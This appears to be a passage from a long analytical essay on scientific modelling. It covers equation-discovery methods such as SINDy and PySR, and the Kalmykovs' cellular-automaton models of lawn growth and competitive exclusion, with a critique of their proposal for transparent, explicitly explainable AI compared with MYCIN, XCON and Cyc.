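Tests of extrapolation are consistent with this. The successful extrapolations that *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reviews for differential equations are mostly near the edge of the training data. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) tested a remedy on three partial differential equations. The researchers found points in a validation region where the network violated the equation most, and trained it further on a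 small number of them. They also let the network's non-linear functions adjust. In the extrapolation region, this reduced the L₂ error, which is based on squared differences, by an average of 40% compared with a standard physics-informed network. Part of the gain came from checking the equation in more places.

The equation also has to cover the condition that changes. *Learning Biomolecular Motion* (2025) gives the example of a model of how molecules bind to a protein, trained at 300 kelvin. The model may be qualitatively wrong at 350 kelvin unless its makers explicitly enforce thermodynamic consistency.

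### Universal differential equations

A universal differential equation has the network inside the equation, in place of an unknown term. Christopher Rackauckas and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020. *Modelling collective cell migration in a data-rich age* (2025) gives the general form as

∂u/∂t = F(u; p) + N(u; θ)

where F is the known part, with parameters p, and N is the network. The tank with a learned outflow law is an example if f is a network. A computer solves the combined equation, so the known part is a hard constraint, whereas in a physics-informed network it is a soft one, as *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) explains. In the tank model, water from the tap cannot disappear between readings.

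A flexible network can, however, fit part of the effect that the known term is meant to describe. Suppose the modeller writes dh/dt = −k√h + N(h), intending N to learn small corrections to Torricelli's law. Then k = 0.16 with N = 0 gives the same levels as k = 0.10 with N = −0.06√h. The modeller therefore cannot identify k from level data, however plentiful, without restricting N.

*Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) reports a test on a chaotic system with one unknown equation, whose true form was dy/dt = x + 0.2y. After training the network, the researchers fitted a formula to its outputs and got 1.01x + 0.17y. They then refined the two coefficients, which matched the true values to three decimal places, and ran the system forward past the end of the data. Because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, they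 also compared the overall shape of the trajectory, and the error was typically under 4%. This impressive extrapolation came from the formula, which the network had helped to find.

### Sparse and symbolic regression

Finding a readable formula is the whole aim of sparse and symbolic regression. The best-known sparse method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016. Its core equation, as given in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026), is

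dX/dt = Θ(X)·Ξ

X holds the measured states, Θ(X) the values of a library of candidate terms, and Ξ their coefficients, most of which should be zero. SINDy fits all the coefficients by least squares, drops the terms whose coefficients are small, and refits the rest, repeating until no more terms are dropped. For the tank, the library might be 1, h, √h and h². With good data, only √h should remain, with a coefficient of −0.16. If the library contained only 1 and h, SINDy would return something like the straight-line model, which predicts that an empty tank keeps draining.

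Symbolic regression searches for a formula without a fixed list of terms. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used it in 2009 to search for physical laws in experimental data, and Miles Cranmer's program PySR (2023) is a common choice today. PySR starts with a population of formulas, recombines parts of the better ones and keeps those that are short and fit the data well. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a cooling object. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes predicted that the object would later be colder than the room, while PySR's formula extrapolated much better.

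Whether these methods find the right equations depends heavily on the data. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari tested SINDy and PySR on a simulated atmosphere with three variables in *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026). They changed one constant so that the system settled to a fixed point, went round a cycle or behaved chaotically, while its equations kept the same form. They scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1 on both terms and coefficients. With about 2,100 noiseless readings, both methods scored at least 0.99 on a large cycle and on the chaotic data. On a small cycle, SINDy levelled off at about 0.64 and PySR at about 0.89. At the fixed point, neither scored above 0.25, even with 10,000 readings.

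If the level h in a tank is always 1 metre, then h, √h and h² all equal 1, and no reading can distinguish them. Gallo and colleagues measure this problem by averaging the product of every pair of library terms over the visited states. (Wiener arranged for the same kind of averages to be 0 or 1.) If the resulting matrix has a zero eigenvalue, some change in the coefficients has no effect on the model's fit to the data, and more readings of the same kind won't help.

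Noise makes recovery much harder. At 10% noise and with simple derivative estimates, SINDy's scores on the large cycle and two chaotic regimes fell to between 0.30 and 0.55. *UNIDE* (2026) tested methods on partial differential equations at the same noise level. SINDy never found exactly the right terms, while a variant, weak SINDy, found them in 49% of cases and UNIDE, a new method that uses trained networks, in 91%. Weak SINDy's coefficients were more accurate than UNIDE's, however. Settings also affect recovery, even without noise. *FoundPDE* (2026) reports that SINDy recovered only 17 of 80 clean trajectories with a standard rule for setting the threshold and a larger library, so the comparison used a different selection rule.

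Some published recovery rates measure how well a model predicts, not whether it contains the correct equations. In *AutoSINDy* (2026), the rate is the share of trials in which a model predicts more than 99% of the variation in a new trajectory, and a separate score checks the terms. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) reports recovering about half of two sets of known equations, also judged by accurate prediction. This criterion can mislead. When Gallo and colleagues removed every true term from SINDy's library, SINDy still predicted new data almost perfectly on two of five small-cycle trajectories.

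Kahlmeyer and colleagues compare the formulas themselves, ignoring any constant factor or offset. By their rule, −0.32√h would count as recovering −0.16√h, although the tank would empty in half the time. On 40 physics formulas, PySR's recovery rate rose from 96.5% with five samples per dimension to 100% with 80. They also report that every known method recovers fewer formulas as the formulas get more complex.

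### Is a recovered formula a mechanism?

As with the logistic equation, the answer depends on what the symbols stand for. If SINDy returns −0.16√h from a record of water levels alone, the result is a compact phenomenological law. One can test whether 0.16 reflects the size of the hole by doubling the hole's area and seeing whether the coefficient doubles.

A formula can also fit the data perfectly and have the wrong physics. Gallo and colleagues mention a planet on a circular orbit. Gravity pulls the planet with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is its distance from the star, while a linear spring would pull with a force proportional to r. On a circular orbit r never changes, so a spring of the right stiffness would produce the same motion. At twice the distance, the same spring would pull eight times as hard as gravity.

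The formulas in *Adaptive tumor growth forecasting via neural & universal ODEs* (2025) are a harder case. For one subject, the recovered law for tumour volume V was

dV/dt ≈ −7.88·V·log(1200/V) + 11.1·V·(1 − V/1200)

The second term is logistic growth. The first has the form of Gompertz growth, another standard model of tumours, but with a minus sign, so it makes the tumour shrink. Formulas for several other subjects have the same pattern. At V = 600, the terms contribute about −5.46 and +5.55 per unit of volume and nearly cancel, which suggests that they jointly fit a curve rather than describe two separate biological processes. Below a volume of about 580, the formula makes the tumour shrink, so a tumour that followed it could never have grown from a few cells.

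The usual search methods also don't measure how uncertain a formula's structure is. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) addresses this with a Bayesian version of symbolic regression and finds, in a bioreactor example, that a well-designed experiment reduces the uncertainty.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that an algorithm that reliably recovers known equations is a credible tool for discovering new ones. This is a fair reason to choose one algorithm over another, but their benchmark data came from formulas, so there was a correct answer to recover. Tumour growth comes from cells and blood supply, and there may be no short formula whose terms correspond to them.

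## Ecological models built as transparent cellular automata

Symbolic regression fits a formula to data, and the terms of that formula may not stand for anything real. A cellular automaton is instead built up from the parts of a system. It is a lattice of sites, each in one of a few states, and all the sites update together by a rule that depends only on neighbouring sites. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised such models in the 1940s, and biologists have since used them to study bacterial aggregation and HIV infection, according to *Modeling formalisms in Systems Biology*.

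Lev and Vyacheslav Kalmykov, who work at two biophysics institutes in Pushchino, Russia, think that cellular automata are the only way to build a true white-box model of a complex system. By "white box" they mean a model that is both readable and true to the mechanism. They call phenomenological models black boxes and include most of textbook ecology among them, such as the logistic equation and the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the numbers of each species slow the growth of the other. Grey boxes mix the two. In their main paper on a single species, *A white-box model of S-shaped and double S-shaped single-species population growth* (2015), they add that for a model to be a white box, the automaton's rules must also come from a theory of the subject.

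### A lawn on a lattice

Their model organism is a lawn grass that spreads by underground shoots. Kalmykov, Kalmykov and colleagues, in *Manifesto for transparent mathematical modeling* (2024), list five components of a cellular automaton, each of which has an ecological meaning:

| Component | Meaning in the lawn |
|---|---|
| Lattice of sites | The habitat; each site is a microhabitat with room and resources for one plant |
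| Set of states | Free, occupied or regenerating |
| Initial pattern | Where the first plants stand |
| Neighbourhood | The sites where a plant's offspring can go |
| Transition rule | Birth, death and recovery of the soil |

A plant lives for one step. Its site then regenerates for one step, while the dead plant decays and the soil recovers. The full rule for one species is short:

| State now | Next, with a living neighbour | Next, without one |
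|---|---|---|
| Free | Occupied | Free |
| Occupied | Regenerating | Regenerating |
| Regenerating | Occupied | Free |

A fourth state marks the border of the habitat and never changes. The cycle of the other three comes from a 1946 paper by Wiener and Rosenblueth on impulses in heart muscle, in which each element rests, fires and then cannot fire again for a while.

### The first steps by hand

A single plant starts in the middle of a square lattice on which each site has four neighbours. After one step, the middle site is regenerating and its four neighbours are occupied. Those four plants could produce 16 offspring, but all four compete for the middle site, and two compete for each of the four diagonal sites. Only nine sites are available, so there are nine plants after the second step. There are 16 after the third, and (t + 1)² after t steps.

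On a lattice of 9 × 9 sites with a border, the colony reaches the edge at step 4. The counts are then

1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 32, 37, 40, 41, 40, 41, …

and the increases are 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which makes a neat S-shaped curve. Growth speeds up while the colony's edge gets longer and slows down as more of that edge runs into the border. At the end the plants occupy alternate sites, like one colour of a chessboard, and switch colours at every step.

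The automaton's S-shaped curve is not logistic, however. Early logistic growth multiplies the population by a nearly constant factor at each step. In the automaton, the factor is 4, then 2.25, then 1.78, and it keeps falling even on an infinite lattice, because a colony grows only at its edge. A colony of 100 plants adds 21 at the next step, or 21%, while a colony of 10,000 adds 201, or 2%. So the automaton gives a mechanism for an S-shaped curve, but not for the logistic curve it is supposed to explain. The logistic equation fits a population that mixes, such as the infected town with random contacts, whereas the automaton fits one that spreads outwards.

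Kalmykov and Kalmykov used a lattice with six neighbours per site, on which one plant grows to 6, 13, 24, 37 and 54 plants over five steps. Without competition for sites, there would have been 7,776 at the fifth step. They ran the model on lattices from 3 × 3 to 98 × 98 sites, 100 times each with different starting positions. Some lattices had a border, and others were joined at opposite edges to form a torus, so a colony that spread past the right edge reappeared on the left. The starting position affected the growth curve only on lattices with a border.

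The double S appears when each plant can reach only three of its six nearest sites. On a torus of 50 × 50 sites, growth nearly stops around step 49, resumes at step 53 and levels off at step 98. Kalmykov and Kalmykov explain that the colony leaves gaps as it spreads, then fills them when it returns out of phase after going round the torus. A more exact explanation is that, with three suitable directions, the sites fall into three groups, and plants in each group have all their offspring in the next, with the third leading back to the first. The whole population therefore occupies one group at a time until it wraps round a torus whose width is not a multiple of three. With a border, it never wraps round. The largest group then contains 834 of the 2,500 sites, which is the maximum population that Kalmykov and Kalmykov report for that case.

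### A longer recovery

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2015) studied four single-species models in *Investigation of individual-based mechanisms of single-species population dynamics*. They found that the whole population dies out if sites take too long to regenerate and, counterintuitively, that greater fertility makes it die out sooner.

The 9 × 9 lattice suggests why. If regeneration takes two steps instead of one, the sites in the middle are still recovering when the plants at the second step could send offspring back to them. By the time these sites are free, no living plant is next to them. The colony becomes a single ring that moves outwards and leaves no plants behind it. The plant counts from step 0 are 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, so the population is extinct at step 9. If each plant can also reach the four diagonal sites, the counts are 1, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 0, so the more fertile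 population runs out of unused sites and is extinct at step 5.

A logistic equation with a fixed K cannot produce this collapse. The automaton does much better because it includes the state of the soil, so one can examine what happens when that state changes. However, the collapse is abrupt partly because every site recovers in exactly the same time.

### Two species on one resource

The most ambitious claims concern the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same limiting resource in the same uniform habitat. The number of similar species in forests, reefs and plankton seems far higher than this principle allows, a conflict ecologists call the biodiversity paradox.

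*A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2012) models two species that use identical resources in identical ways. If both could send offspring to the same site, species 1 always got it. Each plant could have six offspring, which landed exactly two sites away. The researchers placed one plant of each species at random on a torus of 26 × 26 sites, repeated this 200 times, and repeated the whole series 100 times. The two species coexisted in 75% of runs. When the lattice had an odd number of sites along each side, species 1 always eliminated species 2.

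Kalmykov and Kalmykov attribute the coexistence to gaps in the advancing populations, which let one pass through the other without conflict. A parity argument makes this explanation more precise. Every offspring lands an even number of rows and an even number of columns from its parent. If the lattice has even sides, a family that starts in an odd row and an even column always stays in odd rows and even columns. The lattice therefore consists of four separate, interleaved sublattices, and two species that start on different sublattices never compete for a site. On a torus with odd sides, repeated jumps of two eventually reach every site, so the species must meet.

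The second species has a 3/4 probability of landing on a different sublattice from the first. If the two species coexist whenever they start on different sublattices, and the weaker one dies out whenever they share one, they should coexist with probability 3/4 and the weaker one should die out with probability 1/4.

| Species placed | Outcome | Share of runs | By counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both survive | 75.0% | 75.0% |
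| 3 | All three survive | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| 3 | At least two survive | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| 4 | All four survive | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| 4 | At least three survive | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| 4 | At least two survive | 98.6% | 98.4% |

The match is very close. Kalmykov and Kalmykov also report a result they call rather unexpected, that adding species raises the number of runs with some coexistence. This happens because, with more species, at least two are more likely to start on different sublattices.

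The model seems to obey two formulations of the exclusion principle, although Kalmykov and Kalmykov say that it violates the known ones. One condition in the ecologist M. W. Palmer's formulation, which they quote in full, is that the species have the opportunity to compete, and species on separate sublattices have none. An older formulation says that n species need at least n resources. If each sublattice counts as a resource, there are four, and a fifth species could never survive alongside the other four. Kalmykov and Kalmykov themselves describe the mechanism as a special case of species dividing up a resource in space and time.

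Their own version of the principle is that the weaker species will disappear if each of its members meets and loses to a member of the fittest species every time it tries to use a limiting resource. This version avoids counterexamples mostly because it assumes nearly everything it concludes, since a species that always loses the contest for the resources it needs to live will obviously die out.

### Limiting similarity

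A related dispute concerns how similar competing species can be. *Coexistence by virtue of similarity versus dissimilarity* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Ostling, 2011) describes two views. Species may coexist because they differ enough to keep competition tolerable, which implies a limit to similarity, or because they are so similar that neither has much of an advantage. Kalmykov and Kalmykov tested both ideas in 2021 and, as the *Manifesto* reports, rejected limiting similarity.

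*Axiomatic-deductive theory of competition of complete competitors* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2020), which appears to be an earlier version of that work, reports numerical limits on coexistence. In its model, offspring can occupy all six nearest sites, so there are no separate sublattices, and the winner of each contest is random, with a fixed probability for each species. Starting from one plant each, the species coexisted with a difference in competitiveness of up to 31%. When plants initially filled half the habitat at random, the limit was 22%. Unlike the earlier result, this one did not depend on where the first plants stood.

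If 31% is the gap between the two species' probabilities of winning a contest, the stronger species wins 65.5% of contests and the weaker one 34.5%, however many plants of each kind border the site. Even with five strong plants and one weak one, the weak plant's offspring gets the site 34.5% of the time. If each plant instead had its own chance, weighted by its strength, the figure would be 0.345 / (0.345 + 5 × 0.655), or about 9.5%. Kalmykov and Kalmykov chose fixed probabilities to keep out any benefit from numbers, but this gives a large advantage to whichever species is locally rare. One condition on Palmer's list is that rarer species are not disproportionately favoured. In a second version of the model, where local numbers did affect the outcome, the species coexisted with a basic difference of 10%, which is consistent with the rare species' advantage having helped them coexist in the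 first version.

Other theoretical work suggests that similarity can either hinder or help coexistence. *Niche (competition) theory*, a summary of research by Géza Meszéna and colleagues, reports a general result from 2006 that the range of conditions under which species can coexist shrinks, and finally disappears, as they become more similar. Yohay Carmel and colleagues, whose work is described on Technion's *Theoretical community ecology* page, studied how long two species coexist rather than whether they do so forever. They found that similar competitive strength often helps more than differences in resource use. Both findings can be true, since similarity in strength can vary independently of similarity in resource use; the automaton varies only strength.

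### Must a mechanistic model be discrete and deterministic?

*Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) uses these ecological results as a precedent for transparent AI and states that fully mechanistic models are "completely discrete and deterministic". In support, the *Manifesto* argues that the world consists of discrete systems, that differential equations leave out individuals and their local conditions, and that an automaton runs on a computer without rounding errors. *A white-box model of population growth* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2014), a preprint of the single-species paper, also criticises modellers for usually overloading automata with differential equations and randomness, which makes the automata less transparent.

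Grass shoots are certainly discrete. But continuous equations can also represent parts and interactions. Let R be the amount of food in a tank, and let two species with numbers N₁ and N₂ eat it:

dR/dt = s − c₁RN₁ − c₂RN₂
dN₁/dt = (b₁c₁R − m₁)N₁
dN₂/dt = (b₂c₂R − m₂)N₂

Here s is the supply of food, c is how fast each animal finds it, b is the number of offspring per unit of food, and m is the death rate. The population of species 1 holds steady when the food level R equals m₁/(b₁c₁). If this level is 2 units for species 1 and 3 units for species 2, species 1 eats the food down to 2 units, and species 2 then dies faster than it breeds. The equations show how exclusion happens and also predict the effect of an intervention. If the death rate of species 1 rises by 60%, the food level it needs rises to 3.2 units, so species 2 wins.

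Abrams and Rueffler (2009), in *Coexistence and limiting similarity of consumer species*, describe consumer–resource systems as the conceptual basis of much current competition theory. Like Kalmykov and Kalmykov, they are dissatisfied with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which cannot represent the loss of a resource. David Tilman, whose 1987 criticism of phenomenological ecology Kalmykov and Kalmykov often cite, built his own mechanistic theory of competition from consumer–resource differential equations. These equations leave out which individuals are neighbours, which would be a serious fault in a model of a lawn. However, a fixed lattice would be a less faithful model of a well-stirred flask, where individuals have no lasting neighbours.

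The case for requiring a white-box model to be deterministic is weaker still. An ion channel opens and closes at random, and a model that gives it a probability of opening is no less mechanistic for that. In 1992, Jonathan Silvertown and colleagues built an automaton for five grass species, with invasion rates taken from experiments. Kalmykov and Kalmykov class it as grey because its rules involve chance. By this standard, a model that simply assumes species 1 wins every contest is whiter than one with measured rates. They acknowledge that their own model of limiting similarity is also grey, except when the difference between the species is at its maximum.

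Discreteness can also produce behaviour that the organism doesn't have. The 9 × 9 lawn alternates between 40 and 41 plants forever because every plant dies at the same instant, while real shoots are not synchronised. Kalmykov and Kalmykov report such fluctuations in most of their experiments and say they fade as the lattice grows.

A narrower version of the claim holds. One can check every event in a run of an automaton with simple rules, which is an advantage and a reason to call the automaton readable. As with the logistic equation, whether it is mechanistic depends on whether its states and rules correspond to something in the lawn.

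### Knowing the rules and understanding the outcome

Kalmykov and Kalmykov wrote their program by changing the rules in existing code for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. In Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are simple, but their consequences can be hard to foresee. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, a number that is not apparent from the rules. Life can also simulate any computer program, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

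Kalmykov and Kalmykov define understanding as the ability to reproduce an object, in the imagination or on a computer, starting from its elements. By this definition, anyone who can run the Game of Life understands it. The coexistence study shows why this definition is too weak. Its rules were fully visible, and the researchers could watch every plant in every run. Yet they needed 20,000 runs to find that two species coexist 75% of the time, and the figure still seemed to be an unexplained property of the lattice. Someone who notices that offspring always land an even number of rows and columns away can derive the 75% in one line, explain why the result fails if the lattice has one more row and column, and predict what would happen with five species. This explanation follows from the rules but is not stated in them, and more runs would not have revealed it.

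However, a reader can find the parity argument only because Kalmykov and Kalmykov made their model transparent by publishing the exact positions of the offspring.

### From the lattice to a real lawn

A single model can refute a universal claim, even if the model's conditions are unrealistic. Kalmykov and Kalmykov make a similar point in their 2020 paper. Critics had objected that coexistence in another ecologist's model required finely tuned parameters, and they reply that each mechanism works under certain conditions and is reliable under those conditions.

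That is fair, but they also say that their models solved the biodiversity paradox, which is a claim about nature. In the 2012 model, coexistence disappears when the lattice changes from 26 × 26 to 27 × 27, but a real meadow has no such grid. The model also requires every offspring to land exactly two sites away. If a single shoot of the stronger species landed on a neighbouring site, it could start to take over the weaker species' sublattice, because the stronger species wins every contest. Plankton, the classic example of the paradox, drift rather than stay at fixed sites. The result with random contests is less fragile, but applying it to nature would need evidence that real plants have the same advantage when rare.

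Kalmykov and Kalmykov agree with the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1960 that facts cannot prove or disprove the exclusion principle, since one can always suspect that some factor went unnoticed. Experiments could still test the rules of their model. A botanist could measure how far shoots travel, how long bare soil takes to recover, and how often each species wins a contested patch.

No other group seems to have published a replication. PeerJ's *Citation sources* page for the single-species paper shows 16 citing works in one index and five in another. Those listed include one on the corrosion of a copper–nickel alloy and four by Kalmykov and Kalmykov, among them a 2025 study of direct and indirect competition. Of the five works that cite the study of population collapse, two are by the Kalmykovs and two are about laser treatment of surfaces. Replication would not be hard, since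 the *Manifesto* comes with C++ code for the one- and two-species models.

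## The proposal to build AI from transparent mechanistic models

In a 2024 preprint, Kalmykov and Kalmykov proposed building AI the way they had built their lawn model. In their explicitly explainable AI, or XXAI, a deterministic cellular automaton makes decisions by rules derived from a general theory of the subject. As in their ecological work, they use "white box" to mean both readable and mechanistic. According to Kalmykov's list of publications, the journal *Information Fusion* published the paper in 2025 under the same title.

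The proposal is a new form of symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. Kalmykov and Kalmykov think symbolic AI is a white box by nature, and that four barriers have kept it from wide use:

| Barrier | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Opaque mathematics, which describes a whole system and hides its parts | A cellular automaton, in which every site and event is visible |
| Imprecise terms from everyday language | Axioms that make each term explicit |
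| No common ontology, meaning an agreed account of what kinds of things exist and how they are related | A general theory of living systems, as the basis for one |
| Combinatorial explosion, in which each further step multiplies the possibilities to search | Local rules that all sites apply at the same time |

Kalmykov and colleagues call an automaton operationally transparent if its workings are visible, and semantically transparent if its concepts are explicit. The Game of Life is only operationally transparent, because anyone can follow its rules but its "live" cells don't stand for anything in particular.

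Kalmykov and Kalmykov say XXAI can also automatically verify the reliability, security and ethics of a neural network's decisions, during training and afterwards. Their longer-term programme calls for a shared base of first principles for the rational behaviour of any agent, and an ethics common to all people and all forms of AI, but the paper doesn't contain either one.

### From a model of a lawn to a decision

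Kalmykov and Kalmykov write that their analysis "fully confirmed" the hypothesis that such automata can overcome the four barriers. Their evidence is the ecological work, which shows that a computer can run local rules transparently. But none of that work involves an AI system making a decision or checking a neural network.

The later titles in Kalmykov's list also don't suggest a decision task outside ecology. The 2025 study of competition and a May 2026 conference paper on biodiversity are both ecological. The list also includes several talks about military uses. One from 2016 is about whether an automatic control system for a tactical unit is possible, and one from 2019 presents the competition of two species as a prototype for such control. Judging by their titles, these talks are proposals rather than reports of working systems.

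The gap matters because a model of a subject doesn't make decisions on its own. An automaton computes what happens next, but making a decision also requires a set of options and a way to rank their results.

When there are only a few options, this is easy to add. Suppose a gardener has one plant and wants it to fill the 9 × 9 lawn as soon as possible. The gardener can run the automaton once with the plant in the middle and once with it in a corner. The first lawn reaches its maximum of 41 plants at step 8 and the second at step 16, because the farthest site is 8 steps from the middle and 16 from a corner. The gardener should therefore choose the middle. This is a transparent decision based on a transparent model, and it is the best case for XXAI.

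### The search that remains

The published code uses a lattice of 25 × 25 sites, so one step takes 625 applications of the rule. Doubling the number of sites would only double the number of applications, so the computation per step does not explode, however many plants interact.

The problem returns when the gardener has to choose a plan. Five plants can be placed on a 25 × 25 lawn with a border in about 780 billion ways. The automaton can simulate the result of any one placement, but the gardener still needs a way to decide which placements to try. Updating all the sites at once speeds up each trial but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

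Chess is a good example, and Kalmykov and colleagues themselves count it as a cellular automaton because it has a board of ordered cells, a starting pattern and logical rules for moving between states. Its axioms are complete and undisputed. They determine which moves are legal, but offer little help in finding a good one. White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 197,281 possible sequences after two moves by each side and more than 119 million after three. Even though the rules are fully known, the leading chess program, Stockfish, uses an opaque component, a small neural network, to judge the huge numbers of positions it searches.

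Finding the rules also requires a search. The lawn has three main states, and its rule depends on a site and its four neighbours, so there are 3⁵ = 243 situations. A rule can assign any of the three states to each one, which gives 3²⁴³ possible rules, or roughly 10¹¹⁶. Malmygin and Ershov (2025) examine ways to predict an automaton's rules with machine learning in *Construction of cellular automata using machine learning models*. If the learning model is a neural network, the white box's rules come from a black box, but people can still read and test them.

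Kalmykov and Kalmykov would object to looking for rules by trying combinations, a criticism they make of Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer who searched simple automata for the code of the universe. In their view, the rules should come from a theory of the subject. This is reasonable for a lawn, where a short list of assumptions about birth, death and recovery determines the rule, but the approach depends on having such a theory.

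Kalmykov and colleagues also suspect that the universe is a cellular automaton, and they see the effectiveness of board games as confirming this. But the popularity of chess and Go is better evidence of what people enjoy than of how the universe works. Even if the universe were a cellular automaton, its rules would apply at a scale far too small to help with practical decisions, such as whether a bank should approve a loan.

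### A loan application on a lattice

Kalmykov and colleagues say their theory of ecosystems could apply in economics and sociology, because any active structure is an agent with its own habitat. They don't work through an example, but one could be a woman who takes home 2,400 euros a month, spends 1,700 and applies for a loan with repayments of 500.

The most literal translation treats the borrower as the plant and her household budget as the microhabitat. The site is free when she has no loan, occupied while she repays one, and regenerating while she rebuilds her savings. In the lawn model, an occupied site always regenerates at the next step, so every borrower would repay. The model has no state for default, which is what the lender is worried about. A designer can add one, but must then supply a rule for when default happens.

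It is also unclear who her neighbours are. If they are applicants with similar incomes and debts, the automaton would predict her behaviour from what happened to people like her, which is statistics by similarity, at the pit-black end of Schoukens and Ljung's scale. If they are the people who live near her, this would come close to redlining, the now-illegal practice by which American lenders refused loans to whole districts, often Black ones.

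The best neighbours for a borrower in a mechanistic model are the people and firms that pay her or that she pays, such as her employer and her landlord. Kalmykov and Kalmykov allow agents to have different neighbourhoods, which can change over time. But an employer may have thousands of neighbours and a borrower only a few, so the result would be an irregular network that somebody has to map and keep up to date. It would have little in common with a regular lattice on which all sites follow the same rule.

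Some of the axioms are easy to find because they are arithmetic. After the repayment, the woman has 200 euros a month left. If she loses her job and receives 900 in benefits, she will be 1,300 short each month, so savings of 3,000 will last two months and she will miss the third payment. Cutting the repayment to 200 would get her through the third month. This small model is readable, and it represents a real way people come to default.

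The lender can't deduce from any of this whether she will lose her job. It can look up how often people in her occupation lose theirs, but to keep the model deterministic, as Kalmykov and Kalmykov require, the lender would have to model her employer, then the employer's customers, and so on.

Finally, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the lender gains 400 euros if she repays and loses 3,000 if she defaults. It breaks even when

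400(1 − p) = 3,000p

which gives a default probability p of about 11.8%. A bank might stop well below that, while a public lender that wanted to help people start businesses might go above it. A theory of the economy could predict the consequences of each policy, but it couldn't show which one to adopt.

In the conference paper *Transparent modelling and perspectives of the safe artificial intelligence*, Lev Kalmykov (2019) proposes that people create systems of axioms and machines work from them. He thinks machines are unlikely to match the human philosophy behind such axioms, which draws on intuition and a sense of beauty. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hardest parts of the loan decision to whoever writes the axioms. Transparency would let the applicant see the 11.8% threshold and dispute it.

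### Expert systems and Cyc

People have tried writing down the knowledge for such decisions by hand. An expert system is a program that applies rules obtained from specialists, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, had several hundred such rules for diagnosing serious bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. One of them held that an organism that stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN combined them as

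0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the relevant rules. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The test had only ten patients, but the result was impressive for a readable program. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

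MYCIN's rules were readable but not mechanistic. One advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The computer scientist William Clancey pointed out in 1983 that the rule didn't include the reason, which is that tetracycline stains developing teeth. A doctor who knew the reason could decide to break the rule when a child's life was in danger, but MYCIN had no basis for doing so. Kalmykov and Kalmykov's demand for rules derived from a theory is a good response to this kind of defect.

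XCON had more commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation used it from 1980 to work out which cables, cabinets and other parts each computer order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. XCON started with fewer than a thousand rules and had 6,200 by 1987. About half of them changed every year as the products changed, and its maintainers reported that the system was getting harder to modify. Every rule could be inspected, but it still wasn't easy to see how a new rule would affect the others.

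Cyc is the closest precedent for the common ontology that XXAI needs. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that textbooks leave out, such as that people stay dead once they die. In 1986 he expected to need at least 250,000 rules, but by 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, after well over a thousand person-years of work. It had some practical uses, such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records at the Cleveland Clinic, but it never acquired the broad common sense that Lenat hoped would let it learn the rest by reading.

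Two of Cyc's difficulties are directly relevant to XXAI. The first was keeping all of its knowledge consistent. Its developers gave up on this and divided the knowledge into contexts called microtheories. For example, vampires don't exist in the microtheory for the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in the microtheory for the novel. This was a good solution, but it suggests that even a single ontology needs many local theories that disagree. The second difficulty was reasoning speed. Even with explicit terms, the combinatorial explosion made a general method too slow on so much knowledge, so Cyc came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

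In a 2003 trial called Project Halo, three teams, one from Lenat's company, each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and had their programs answer exam questions. The best results were equivalent to about a 3 on the 5-point scale of the American Advanced Placement exam, and the work cost around $10,000 a page. Kalmykov and Kalmykov hope to need far fewer rules by deriving them from a few axioms. Their lawn model needs only a few rules, but it has to represent only one kind of event, the replacement of one plant by another.

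### Where networks and explicit rules already work together

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logic, and have been much more successful at difficult reasoning than expert systems or Cyc. Biryukov and Dudkin (2025), in *Explainability and interpretability are important aspects in ensuring the security of decisions*, link the development of explainable AI to such combinations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, explores logical systems for law, medicine and government as an alternative to tools that only approximate a model's reasoning after the fact. But combining the two doesn't make the whole system a white box. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes mixed designs as partially interpretable.

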